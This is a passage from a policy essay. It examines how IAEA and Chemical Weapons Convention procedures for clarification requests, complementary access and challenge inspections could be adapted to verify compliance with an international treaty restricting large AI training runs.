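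The inspectors still found an "apparent discrepancy" in the accounts of uranium-235, the isotope needed for bombs, at both enrichment plants. The plants had probably measured their leftover depleted uranium carelessly because it was worth so little. Since the other records agreed with one another, the IAEA reported in September 1992 that it had found "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

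Six months later, on 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed the bomb programme. The inspectors had been right about the material, because South Africa had melted down the bombs' uranium and included it in the declaration. One of them recalled that the agency would have had to raise the matter anyway, since there was far more highly enriched uranium than the country's research reactor needed. But the inspectors had also visited a building on an air force range in the Kalahari desert, which officials told them was a store and workshop. They found no evidence of nuclear tests there. The building stood on South Africa's intended test site, which the inspectors later helped to fill with sand and cement.

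"No evidence" therefore had a narrow meaning. A chip register could have the same limitation, since it could correctly list every chip in a country and still reveal nothing about a banned training run the year before.

After the disclosure, South Africa opened the weapons records too. Inspectors spent about four days in a vault matching numbered parts to individual bombs, then loaded the papers onto trucks and burned them in the desert so that nobody could use them again. Olli Heinonen, another former head of IAEA safeguards, traced the later work in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014). By September 1993, the agency could conclude that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium matched what the pilot plant could have produced. Its statement for 2010 was the first to include South Africa among the countries where all nuclear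 material remained in peaceful use.

South Africa supplied enough detail for others to check that the amount of uranium it had produced equalled the amount in storage, though it never proved that it had no hidden uranium. This check was possible because inspectors could focus on two enrichment plants. Chips come from few manufacturers, so an inspectorate could try the same comparison between total deliveries and declared stocks, but there is no equivalent production total for the computing done on those chips.

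Better records were only part of the reason South Africa succeeded. Its government had decided to give up the bomb and wanted others to believe it. Iraq's government had spent years misleading inspectors and was dealing with countries that wanted to remove it from power. The records still made a difference, because no one could have determined from South Africa's good intentions alone how much uranium the pilot plant had produced.

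### Should the state carry the burden?

The best argument for shifting the burden is that the state has the evidence. It can enter its own buildings, question its own engineers and order companies to hand over their logs, while an outsider may have only a sales record and a satellite image. This is a convincing reason to shift the burden of production, but it does not justify shifting the burden of persuasion too, because a state with access to all its files may still find that nobody recorded what happened to a server.

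Supporters of shifting the burden of proof can reply that if missing records never count against a state, a dishonest state will avoid keeping records or destroy them. The agreement could prevent this by listing the records that states must keep and making their absence a breach. That follows the reasoning in *Diallo*, where the judges drew conclusions from missing documents only if someone should have produced them. But such a list would conflict with privacy. Baker and colleagues suggest letting operators delete customer data after a few days, and an operator with that permission could not fairly lose a case six months later for lack of logs.

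Innocent gaps in records are the main practical argument against going further. In the earlier example of an inspectorate that receives 2,000 reports a year, its test produced about 100 false alarms and 1.6 true ones. Suppose that honest states can fully document their explanation nine times out of ten, and that cheats can forge a convincing one three times out of ten. If every undocumented case counted as a breach, the results would be:

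100 × 0.10 = 10 honest reports judged to be violations

1.6 × 0.70 ≈ 1.1 real violations found

About nine findings in ten would be wrong. If the inspectorate acted only on reports that failed two independent tests, there would be about 0.5 wrongful findings a year and 0.9 correct ones, so about one in three would still be wrong. That error rate may be low enough for ordering another inspection, but it is far too high for imposing sanctions.

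States also worry that rivals would use questions to learn their secrets. If any allegation obliged a state to open its files, a rival could invent an anomaly at whichever laboratory interested it most. Rivals would be much less tempted to do this if each question had to cite a specific mismatch and the inspectorate, rather than the rival, asked it.

South Africa's experience suggests that a state can answer inspectors' questions convincingly without revealing everything. It withheld the shipping documents for its uranium imports to protect its suppliers. Later it let only the head of the inspection team and one colleague see the bomb records. The inspectors still reached their main conclusions, though these were mostly about physical material. A question about how a company trains its models would be harder to answer without revealing the methods the company wants to keep secret.

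Unequal power is the hardest objection to answer. Iraq had to prove its innocence because it had lost a war. No one could have imposed the same terms on the United States or the Soviet Union, and a compute agreement would depend on the United States and China, both of which can veto Security Council action. Even if the same rule applied to everyone, a small country that failed to explain 2,000 chips might face sanctions, while a large one might face only a critical report. Goldschmidt acknowledges the same problem in nuclear safeguards, where states that break the rules hope that a permanent member will protect them.

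For this reason, it seems wise to shift the burden of persuasion only where the state agreed in advance to keep the relevant record, such as the location of a registered chip, and to limit the consequences to further questions and access. The accuser should still have to prove that a state carried out a banned training run, but should be allowed to rely more freely on inference, as the judges allowed Britain to do in the Corfu Channel case. Some cheats would escape punishment, but great powers are more likely to accept this arrangement, and an honest state that had lost an invoice would face more inspections instead of sanctions.

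## Questions and complementary access under the IAEA Additional Protocol

The IAEA already has a procedure for asking a state about an unexplained mismatch and then, if necessary, visiting. It comes from the Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can add to its ordinary safeguards agreement with the agency. The IAEA says the Protocol's main aim is to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. The agency's Board of Governors approved the model text in May 1997. According to the IAEA, 144 of the 191 states with a safeguards agreement had a protocol in force by 30 June 2025.

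### Why accountancy was not enough

States had to answer the IAEA's questions long before the Additional Protocol of 1997. *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968) required a state to provide "amplifications or clarifications" of any report if the agency asked. But the reports covered only material and facilities already under safeguards. INFCIRC/153, the model agreement of 1972, covered all of a state's peaceful nuclear material but limited routine inspections to agreed points in declared facilities. Material accountancy could reveal that some declared material was missing, but not that the state had undeclared material elsewhere.

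Iraq took advantage of this by building undeclared nuclear installations at its Tuwaitha research center, almost next door to a reactor that the IAEA was inspecting (Hirsch 2004, *The IAEA Additional Protocol*). Before the 1991 Gulf War, outside estimates put Iraq at least four or five years away from having enough material for a bomb. After the war, David Kay, a senior IAEA official, testified that it had been 12 to 18 months away. The agency could have demanded a special inspection of other places, but it had hardly ever used that power.

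The IAEA's staff, known as the Secretariat, drafted a protocol to close the gap, and a committee of member states negotiated it between July 1996 and April 1997. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces the main disputes through the committee's records. This account is useful because the Protocol does not define several of its most important words.

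### From declaration to visit

A workshop that makes rotor tubes, the spinning parts of the centrifuges that enrich uranium, may handle no uranium itself and so fall outside nuclear accountancy. Article 2.a of the IAEA's model text still requires the state to declare the workshop and the scale of its operations. The declaration also covers every building on a nuclear site, uranium mines, exports of specialised equipment, government-backed research related to nuclear fuel, and the state's nuclear plans for the next ten years. For some private research, the state only has to make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information.

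Article 3 gives the state 180 days to submit its first declaration. The state must then send an update by 15 May each year, covering the previous calendar year, even if nothing has changed. A workshop that opens in early January could therefore go undeclared for more than 16 months. That would be far too slow for AI chips, and the MIRI draft's 90-day updates are a better model.

Suppose the state declares that the workshop makes 500 tubes a year, but trade records show that it bought enough steel for 2,000. Article 2.c lets the IAEA ask the state to clarify anything it has declared, as long as the question is relevant to safeguards. The article sets no deadline for the answer, and the only request with a fixed deadline is a request to confirm an import. The state could delay its reply about the steel for months without clearly breaking a rule, so a compute agreement should set a deadline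 for answering every question.

If the answer does not settle the matter, the IAEA can ask for complementary access, the Protocol's term for a visit. The grounds for a visit depend on the place:

| Place | Ground for access | If the state is unable to provide access |
|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site, or another declared location with nuclear material | to assure the absence of undeclared material and activities | no exception |
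| A closed-down nuclear facility | to confirm that it has closed down | no exception |
| A declared location without nuclear material, such as the workshop | to resolve a question or inconsistency | every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA through other means |
| Anywhere else the IAEA names | to resolve a question or inconsistency, starting with environmental samples | the same, or access to an adjacent location |

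Environmental samples are swipes of dust, soil or water that a laboratory can test for traces of nuclear material.

Article 4.d protects the state from a hasty accusation. The IAEA must give the state a chance to explain the steel before asking to visit the workshop, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Even then, the IAEA may not draw any conclusion until the state has had a chance to explain. The state might show, for example, that the workshop resold most of the steel to a maker of aircraft parts.

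To visit the workshop, inspectors must give at least 24 hours' written notice, with their reasons and a list of what they plan to do. Once inside, they may look around, take samples, measure radiation and examine production and shipping records. State officials may accompany them but not delay them. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site for another purpose and want to see a different building there, they need to give only two hours' notice, or less in "exceptional circumstances".

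The state can request managed access under Article 7 to protect commercial secrets, meet safety and security requirements, or prevent the spread of information that could help others build nuclear weapons. Hirsch's examples include covering equipment and turning off computers. The arrangements must still allow inspectors to resolve the question they came to investigate.

The IAEA then has 60 days to tell the state what its inspectors did. It must report its findings on any question within 30 days of reaching them, and its overall conclusions once a year. The Secretariat's early drafts had no separate article on these reports, and Japan and the United States proposed one. The article is valuable to an honest state, which would otherwise not know whether the IAEA still doubted its explanation.

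### Why the IAEA may not check everything

Article 4.a bars the IAEA from "mechanistically or systematically" seeking to verify the expanded declaration. Rosenthal and colleagues give two reasons why states wanted this limit. Some states, and perhaps most, thought the agency sometimes carried out its accountancy checks by rote, without judging whether they were worthwhile. The Protocol would also bring inspectors into private businesses outside the nuclear industry, where governments had less control and some faced constitutional limits on searches.

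Japan proposed the ban on "systematic or mechanistic" checks in 1996. It also wanted to allow visits only to resolve questions and inconsistencies, as did Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, Cuba and Egypt. Brazil also wanted the inconsistency to be "significant". Germany supported the ban on systematic checks but did not think a visit should always require a question.

Australia, Denmark, Greece, New Zealand and Sweden argued that inspectors also needed access to check whether a state's declared programme was consistent with its nuclear material and production capacity. The United States wanted largely unrestricted access to buildings on nuclear sites. Iraq's conduct supports the American position. If inspectors at Tuwaitha had needed to identify a specific inconsistency before entering a neighbouring building, Iraq could have kept them out by making its paperwork consistent.

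The committee compromised by using different rules for different places. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site without a prior question, but they need one to visit the rotor workshop. The Secretariat gave up little, since it had never planned to verify the expanded declarations systematically. The committee also rejected Brazil's proposed word "significant", which would have let a state contest every request by arguing that the inconsistency was too small. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude from the record that the Secretariat decides whether a question exists.

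The committee never defined "mechanistically" or "systematically", and some delegations could not tell the two apart. Rosenthal and colleagues infer that the IAEA should not treat the expanded declaration the way it treats nuclear accounts, for which inspectors seek a statistically sound conclusion about every balance.

This limit makes sense for a general description of a research programme, but copying it for a chip register would be a mistake. Random sampling lets inspectors check a small share of the chips and still probably detect a large substitution. The committee rejected random sampling as a basis for complementary access after the United States objected that it contradicted the idea of choosing places selectively. A compute agreement could allow systematic, random checks of chips and reserve the Protocol's selective approach for declarations of what the chips were used for.

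### What the visits have achieved

IAEA inspectors carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. That total includes routine inspections and other visits as well as complementary access, so it is an upper limit on how often the agency used the Protocol's powers.

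The IAEA's annual conclusions are more informative about results. According to a summary of the IAEA's 2024 findings by the JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, one more than in 2023. In another 61, it had seen no sign that anyone had diverted declared material, but it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material or activities. It drew no conclusion about the remaining state, which had an outdated exemption for countries with little nuclear material.

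Another 45 states had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol. For these states, the IAEA concluded at most that declared material remained in peaceful use. The Protocol therefore lets inspectors conclude more, but they can take years to determine whether a state's declarations are complete. Parties to a compute agreement would probably want an answer sooner, because a banned training run might last only a few weeks.

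A visit can also raise a larger question than the one it was meant to answer. The IAEA has reported that inspectors using complementary access in Iran found particles of man-made uranium at three undeclared locations.

### Are the powers too narrow?

The Protocol does not allow inspections anytime and anywhere, and another state's accusation does not trigger one. Hirsch concludes that even its broadest inspection powers are not invasive. At an undeclared place that the IAEA names, inspectors may at first only take environmental samples. They may look around and measure radiation only if the samples do not resolve the question. Joining the Protocol is also voluntary, so a government that plans to cheat can stay out. Critics can therefore fairly argue that the powers are weakest where a secret programme is most likely to be.

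The reply is that states would not have accepted wider powers. Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain, which all had large civilian nuclear industries, opposed American efforts to strengthen the draft because the same rules would not apply to the United States. According to Hirsch, President Clinton ended the deadlock by promising to apply the new measures in the United States as fully as its status as a nuclear-weapon state allowed.

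Domestic law was another obstacle. Australia argued that a state could not join a treaty and then use its domestic circumstances to avoid its obligations. Spain accepted that international law prevailed over domestic law but considered parts of the draft unacceptable because they contradicted constitutional rules on private property. Rosenthal and colleagues write that the committee had to choose between a much weaker protocol and a large expansion of government control over private business. The committee avoided both by using the phrase "every reasonable effort", which the chairman stressed was a serious obligation.

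The record supports the reply as an account of 1997, when governments were first asking ordinary manufacturers to admit nuclear inspectors, but the reply is less convincing as a guide to compute. The MIRI draft would move every large set of chips into declared facilities, and a government could make consent to inspection a condition of operating such a facility. The parties could then require access to those facilities without exception, as the Protocol does for nuclear sites, and keep the "other means" alternative for offices, warehouses and homes.

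The American exemption would be much harder to copy. The US version of the Protocol lets the government exclude activities of "direct national security significance". In a 2002 letter to the IAEA, the United States said that it alone would decide when to use this exclusion and that it would make "full and repeated use" of it. The exclusion did limited harm to nuclear safeguards because the United States was already entitled to have nuclear weapons. In a compute agreement, inspectors would look for violations mainly in the United States and China, and such an exclusion could hide the sites that most worried the other side.

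### Deciding what to ask about a data center

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, a conference paper (Krawec, 2026), looks for AI equivalents of 24 of the agency's tools. It rates each for technical difficulty, need for international cooperation, political support and time needed to introduce it, and discusses three in detail.

A database of public information received the highest rating. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting it. A version for AI could add patents and records of hardware shipments. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or developer.

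Krawec gave voluntary reports by AI companies a medium rating because they depend on the companies' goodwill. Krawec gave an inventory of the hardware at each data center a low rating because it needs a central body with the power to demand it. The MIRI draft would create such a body, so the low rating reflects the politics more than any difficulty in listing chips.

All three tools help inspectors notice a mismatch but do not resolve it. If a company announced a large new model and its government had declared no matching training run, the public database alone would justify a question. Inspectors might need to enter the data center to check the answer.

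### How much notice to give

The IAEA's committee argued at length over how much notice inspectors should give. The Secretariat first wanted to give none when inspectors were already on a site, while Algeria asked for at least 36 hours and Egypt and Syria for 48, wherever the visit took place. The Secretariat cited its field trials, in which inspectors already on a site reached another building there within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. The two hours' notice in the final rule should therefore give an honest operator plenty of time.

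It might also be adequate for chips. The 2,000 missing H100s from the earlier example would fill 250 standard eight-chip servers. If a crew needs half an hour to disconnect one server and load it onto a lorry, ten crews could remove all 250 in 12.5 hours. They could empty the room with 24 hours' notice, but with two hours' notice they could remove only 40 servers, and the empty racks would be hard to explain.

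No practical notice period would be short enough to stop an operator from hiding a training run, because the operator could halt the run and delete its files in minutes. Nuclear inspectors can tolerate some delay because uranium tends to leave particles that cleaning may not fully remove. Computing leaves no such residue, so compute inspectors would need records made before the notice arrived and stored where the operator could not alter them.

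These records could include camera footage, readings from the inspectors' own power sensors and time-stamped hashes of network traffic. A visit the next day could still be useful, because the operator would have to produce jobs that matched the records. Without them, even a surprise visit would show only what the chips were doing at that moment.

A clarification request warns the operator that inspectors have noticed a problem. This does little harm if the question is about missing serial numbers, since the manufacturer has its own copy of the sales records. But if inspectors suspect that a banned run is in progress, they could lose the evidence by asking about it first. Article 4.d allows the IAEA to visit first and hear the explanation later when there is a similar risk. A compute agreement could also require the operator to preserve all logs and saved models, and to leave the hardware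 in place, as soon as it receives a question.

### What inspectors could see and copy

The Protocol lists permitted activities for each kind of place, and a compute agreement could list them for each kind of question:

| Question | What inspectors would need | What the operator could shield |
|---|---|---|
| Are the missing chips here? | serial numbers, a physical count, shipping records | screens, customers' names, the contents of the servers |
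| Could these chips train a large model together? | a view of the cables and network switches, a test of connection speeds | the data passing through them |
| Did the declared job run? | traffic hashes, power recordings, a repeat of part of the job on a trusted computer | the model and the users' prompts, if inspectors see only whether the results match |
| Did someone carry out a banned training run? | job logs, training code, saved copies of the model | unrelated customers' work |

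Managed access would work well for questions about hardware. Inspectors can read a serial number without learning anything about the model on the chip, and they could leave with a list of numbers and photographs of cabinets. It would be much less effective for a suspected training run, because the code that would answer the question may also contain the company's best ideas, which inspectors could remember even if they read the code only on site.

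Letting inspectors copy a model would be more dangerous than letting them read its code. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Germany raised a similar concern about centrifuge designs in 1996. It wanted managed access to cover information that could help others build weapons, and the committee agreed. By the same reasoning, inspectors should test a suspicious model on site and take away only the results.

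Some nuclear precautions would backfire in a data center. Turning off a computer protects secrets in a centrifuge workshop, but turning off an AI server would stop the job that inspectors came to see and clear the server's working memory. The operator should therefore be allowed to switch off the screens but not the chips. Access to an adjacent location would also be less useful than it is for environmental sampling. Inspectors there could measure the data center's electricity supply or waste heat, which would show that the building was busy but not which model it was training.

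The categories of information that a state may protect also need careful drafting. The Netherlands objected to protecting "classified" information because a state could put that label on anything, and Australia had similar doubts about "national security interests". Neither phrase is in Article 7. The state decides which items fall into the remaining categories, such as commercially sensitive information, while the IAEA decides what its inspectors need to do. This division seems right for data centers too, because an operator that controlled both decisions could end an inspection by labeling the job logs a trade secret.

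Rosenthal and colleagues point out that the Protocol does not explain how the two sides should agree on managed access within a notice period of 24 hours, let alone two hours. Article 7.b allows a state to identify sensitive places when it submits its declaration. South Africa called advance identification impractical, but the Secretariat reported that it had worked easily in the field trials. For data centers, it would be better to settle the arrangements when the state registers each building, including which rooms inspectors may enter, which cabinets they may open and whose computer they will use. An operator could then not use a dispute over secrecy to gain time to delete files.

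## Clarification requests under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Unlike the Additional Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives states ten days to answer each other's questions and lets any state demand an inspection of any other. Scher and colleagues modelled the clarification procedure in their draft on the Convention's. The Convention's inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. All member states meet in its Conference, and 41 of them sit on its Executive Council. A Director-General heads the Technical Secretariat, which employs the inspectors.

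### Ten days to answer

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets a state put its question directly to another government or send it through the Executive Council:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| One state questions another directly, and the other answers | 10 days |
| A state asks the Council to obtain an answer, and the Council forwards the question | 24 hours |
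| The questioned state answers the Council | 10 days |
| The Council passes the answer to the state that asked | 24 hours |
| That state considers the answer inadequate and requests more | none |
| The Council may have the Director-General appoint experts, who report on the facts | none |
| The state is still dissatisfied and requests a special Council session | none |
| The doubt remains, and the state requests a special session of the Conference | available 60 days after the request to the Council, or sooner if the state considers the matter urgent |

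A first answer through the Council can therefore take 12 days. The later steps have no deadlines of their own, so a state that answers evasively can use up most of the 60 days. Both special sessions can only recommend measures.

The 8,000 H100s in the earlier example, running at half their 16-bit peak speed, could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 60 days. That is enough for 20 of the training runs that the MIRI draft would ban.

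To ask another state directly for clarification under Article IX, a state only has to believe that something casts doubt on the other's compliance. The Council must tell all member states about any request for clarification, which probably discourages frivolous ones. A state under suspicion can also ask the Council to clarify its own situation, and a compute agreement could usefully copy this. A government that knows a rival is spreading rumours about one of its data centers could then request clarification itself, without waiting for an accusation.

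Under paragraph 2, a state that receives a direct request must supply enough information to answer the doubt and explain how that information "resolves the matter". Under the same standard, if the state with 2,000 missing H100s sent the inspectorate 40,000 pages of shipping records, it would also have to identify the records that cover the missing serial numbers and show that they account for all 2,000 chips.

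Paragraph 4, which governs questions sent through the Council, requires only "the clarification", without an explanation. There seems to be no good reason for the difference, and a compute agreement should require an explanation in both cases. Article IX also lets the state that asked decide whether an answer is adequate.

### Challenge inspections

A state can request a challenge inspection of any place in another state's territory without first requesting clarification, but it must supply the information behind its suspicion. The Director-General checks that the request is in order and notifies the other state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. Under the Convention's Verification Annex, the inspected state must let them into the site within 108 hours after they arrive.

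The inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The Council may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Stopping an inspection takes a three-quarters majority of all members (31 of 41), so a powerful ally of the accused state cannot block one alone. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state may take part in the decision.

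Paragraph 11 gives the inspected state "the right and the obligation" to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. The obligation places a burden of production on the state, whose officials must present evidence as well as give inspectors access. The right protects an honest state, which can insist on showing inspectors its records before they leave with a false impression. A state that makes every reasonable effort but fails to settle the doubt has not violated the paragraph.

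The inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to the Convention and propose alternatives to full access. The inspectors' report, which goes to every member state, must describe what they found and how well the state cooperated. The Council then considers whether anyone broke the Convention and whether the accuser abused the right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, it may have to pay some of the costs.

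### How states have used Article IX

States have mostly raised doubts in private consultations. A direct answer goes only to the government that asked, so there is no public count of these exchanges.

The best-known formal request followed the 2020 poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. In October 2021, 45 states sent Russia questions under paragraph 2. Russia replied two days later, well within the deadline, but largely by putting its own questions to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The exchange did not establish who had poisoned Navalny, and none of the 45 states later requested a challenge inspection.

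No state has requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the Convention took effect. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that these inspections go unused when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. Under the three-quarters rule, the patron cannot stop the inspection, but it can retaliate against the accuser or protect the violator from consequences. This may well explain why nobody requested an inspection of Syria, whose government had Russian support. It cannot fully explain why challenge inspections go unused, because states without a patron have not faced one either.

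Article IX gives an accuser other reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. The information the accuser must supply could expose a spy or an intercepted phone line. The accused state has several days to clean the site. If inspectors then find nothing, it can present their report as proof of innocence while the Council considers whether the accuser abused the procedure. The accused state could also respond by requesting an inspection of the accuser.

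Addressing the growing number of allegations of chemical weapons use, the OPCW's Director-General said that under the Convention the Secretariat, the organisation's staff, "cannot initiate any investigation" and that only member states can take decisive action (*Opening Statement by the Director-General*, OPCW, 2025).

Syria kept undeclared chemical weapons for more than a decade while other parties to the convention could have requested a challenge inspection. This is strong evidence against the argument that the threat of an inspection deters cheating even if no one requests one.

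### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed many people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It declared a stock of chemicals and 27 production facilities. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), all 27 facilities and all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014 have been destroyed. However, the inspectors could not establish that Syria's declaration was complete.

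In 2014, the Secretariat formed a Declaration Assessment Team to question the Syrian government about gaps and contradictions in its declaration. The team compared Syria's statements with documents, interviews and laboratory samples. In one case, Syria had declared a production facility but said it had never made chemical weapons there. In 2020, OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias told the UN Security Council that the team's evidence pointed to nerve agents. The Secretariat asked Syria to declare what it had made at the site and how much.

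By early 2021, the team had held 24 rounds of consultations, and Syria had amended its declaration 17 times. The amendments are ambiguous evidence of progress, because each item Syria added was also an admission that it had left something out. Syria then refused a visa to one of the team's experts, which delayed the next round. Article IX's ten-day deadline did not apply, because the questions came from the Secretariat and not from another state.

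In July 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three chemical attacks in March 2017, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and resolve every outstanding issue with its declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended several of Syria's rights under the Convention.

As of May 2026, the Secretariat had resolved seven of the 26 outstanding issues it had recorded since 2014. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions.

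Syria's government fell in December 2024, and its successor let the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW said it had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved. Between March 2025 and May 2026, the inspectors visited more than 20 places, took samples and interviewed former weapons experts. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agent.

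In May 2026, inspectors visiting undeclared sites in Syria found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, and thousands of pages of documents. Hit 96.7 reported a total of more than 70 munitions, as well as ingredients for sarin. Some of the rockets were the type used in the Ghouta attack, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Britain's delegate told the Security Council that the find was further proof of deception by former president Bashar al-Assad. Russia's delegate objected to how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame.

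The new government has since amended the declaration as the procedure intends. It added 42 of the bombs, and inspectors verified their destruction in August (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). It has also reported another production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to Al-Monitor (2026). By October, it had handed over about 100,000 documents (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026). In late November, Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile from the old programme, again with OPCW verification (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

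Syria did not have to finish all this before regaining its rights. The 2021 decision had made their return conditional on Syria completing every measure the Council had demanded. In November 2025, the Conference let the Council decide based on Syria's progress so far, and on 9 July 2026 the Council adopted a decision to reinstate the rights, according to the Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026).

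Difficulties can remain even when a state cooperates. In January 2026, the Syrian army began investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo that Syria had already reported to the inspectors. In March, fighting in the region forced the OPCW's staff to leave the country, and visits resumed only after security improved.

Syria and Iraq both left inspectors with years of unresolved questions, but Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles. A long list of unresolved questions was therefore good evidence that a declaration was unreliable, but inspectors could infer little from it about what was missing.

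The questions worked fairly well as a warning to other governments not to trust the declaration, and the discoveries of 2026 have vindicated that warning. But the questions did not get honest answers from Assad's government, and a shorter deadline probably would not have either.

### The MIRI draft's faster clock

Under Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state with a concern about another state would notify that state, the inspectorate's Director-General and the draft's own Executive Council. The notified state would have to acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Scher and colleagues halved the Convention's ten-day limit because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

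If the answer did not settle the matter, the state could ask the Council for help. The Council could have the inspectorate collect more documents or hold closed technical sessions, but the draft sets no deadline for these steps.

The state could also request a challenge inspection under Article X of the draft. The Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, whereas under the Convention an inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it. The inspected state would then have to grant access within 24 hours, much sooner than under the Convention. While inspectors waited, officials from another party could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. These searches would make it hard to remove chips, but they would not make it harder to delete files.

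Waiting five days for an answer and another 24 hours for access would take six days, even if the Council decided instantly. In that time, about 3,900 H100s running at half their peak 16-bit speed could complete a banned run. Inspectors who suspect that a run is in progress should therefore not wait for an answer. The draft seems to allow this, because it requires only "credible information" for a challenge inspection, without a clarification request having failed first.

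No state would face more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council raised the limit. That would be enough if inspections stayed as rare as they have been under the Convention, but not if they became a routine response to anomalies. In the earlier example, an honest state with 100 sites faced about 20 false alarms a year, which would use up the entire allowance. Visiting the 100 or so additional locations in Syria would take more than five years at 20 inspections a year. A dishonest state could exploit the limit by making harmless sites look suspicious.

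Article XI also omits the most useful part of the Convention's procedure, the requirement to explain how the information provided resolves the matter. It requires only "clarification" within five days. A government could claim to have met that deadline by replying that it had looked into the concern and found no violation. Adding the Convention's requirement would take one sentence.

### Are five days enough?

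The American rules for answering Article IX requests suggest that five days would be tight. Under the eCFR's *Clarification procedures; challenge inspection requests pursuant to Article IX of the Convention*, a company has five working days to answer an official request for information from the US Commerce Department. If the request arrives on a Monday, the company has until the following Monday, which leaves the government about three of the Convention's ten days to review the material and write an answer. Under the MIRI draft, the government's answer would be due on the Saturday, two days before the company's deadline.

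Companies could respond faster if the law required it, because the inspectorate would already have much of the relevant material on file, including run reports and chip registers. Answering a question about a declared run or a batch of missing chips would often only require finding the right entry.

Retrieving machine records is not the slow part either. Suppose a site with 8,000 chips keeps nine sensor readings per chip every second for 90 days:

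8,000 × 7.78 × 10⁶ seconds × 9 ≈ 5.6 × 10¹¹ readings

At eight bytes each, they take up about 4.5 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transmit in an hour. The copies of a model saved during training take up more space if there are many of them, but the operator could make them available on site.

Working out what the records mean takes longer. If 1.55 million chip-hours are unexplained, engineers have to match job logs to customers, faults and repairs, and some of those engineers may have left the company. Checking the result by re-running 1% of a permitted run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP would take 128 H100s about 40 hours at half their peak speed. That fits into five days only if somebody has already prepared the code, the data and a trusted computer.

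Some honest states would miss the deadline for reasons that have little to do with computing. If a German company trained the model in a Malaysian data center, two governments would have to collect the records and agree on an answer. A defence ministry would need to review its logs for secrets before releasing them. An operator allowed to delete old customer data might be unable to answer fully.

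Five days therefore seems long enough to produce existing records, but too short for an investigation. It would be better to divide the duty into stages. Within 36 hours, the state would confirm that the operator had preserved its logs and saved models. Within five days, it would hand over existing records and either explain the anomaly or say what work remained and when it would be finished. The inspectorate would need to limit extensions, because Syria's 24 rounds of consultations show how long a government can prolong the process.

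### Inspections without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a way to inspect a site without one state first having to accuse another. Their proposal, published by Uppsala University in June 2026, came out of a two-day workshop on arms control data. A new organisation would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports, cloud use, and data that operators volunteer. An anomaly in computing would automatically trigger the right to a challenge inspection.

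The three researchers base much of the design on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Treaties between two states used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while treaties among many states used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time. Institutions also used remote monitoring at eight or nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. These figures support an international inspectorate with its own sensors. They provide little evidence about automatic triggers, which remain untested. The researchers leave the calibration to future work.

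A trigger is attractive because governments would agree on it before knowing whom it would affect. A small state would not have to confront a great power or reveal an intelligence source, and the inspected state could treat the visit as routine. The MIRI draft would provide some of these benefits, because its Council could consider an inspection based on the inspectorate's own analysis, without a request from any state, though the Council would still have to agree to the inspection.

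Few governments would open their data centers to inspectors if 98% of alarms were false, as they were with the single test in the earlier example. Requiring a mismatch on two independent tests cut the total in that example to about six alarms a year. An inspectorate could manage six inspections a year, and each state would rarely face one.

A trigger can also respond only to what the sensors cover. Operators with something to hide would not volunteer data, and a state that controls its electricity grid could falsify the readings. A cheat could stay just below public thresholds, and secret ones would invite complaints of bias. A whistleblower or a foreign intelligence agency may be the only source of evidence about a small hidden site, and in that case somebody still has to make an accusation.

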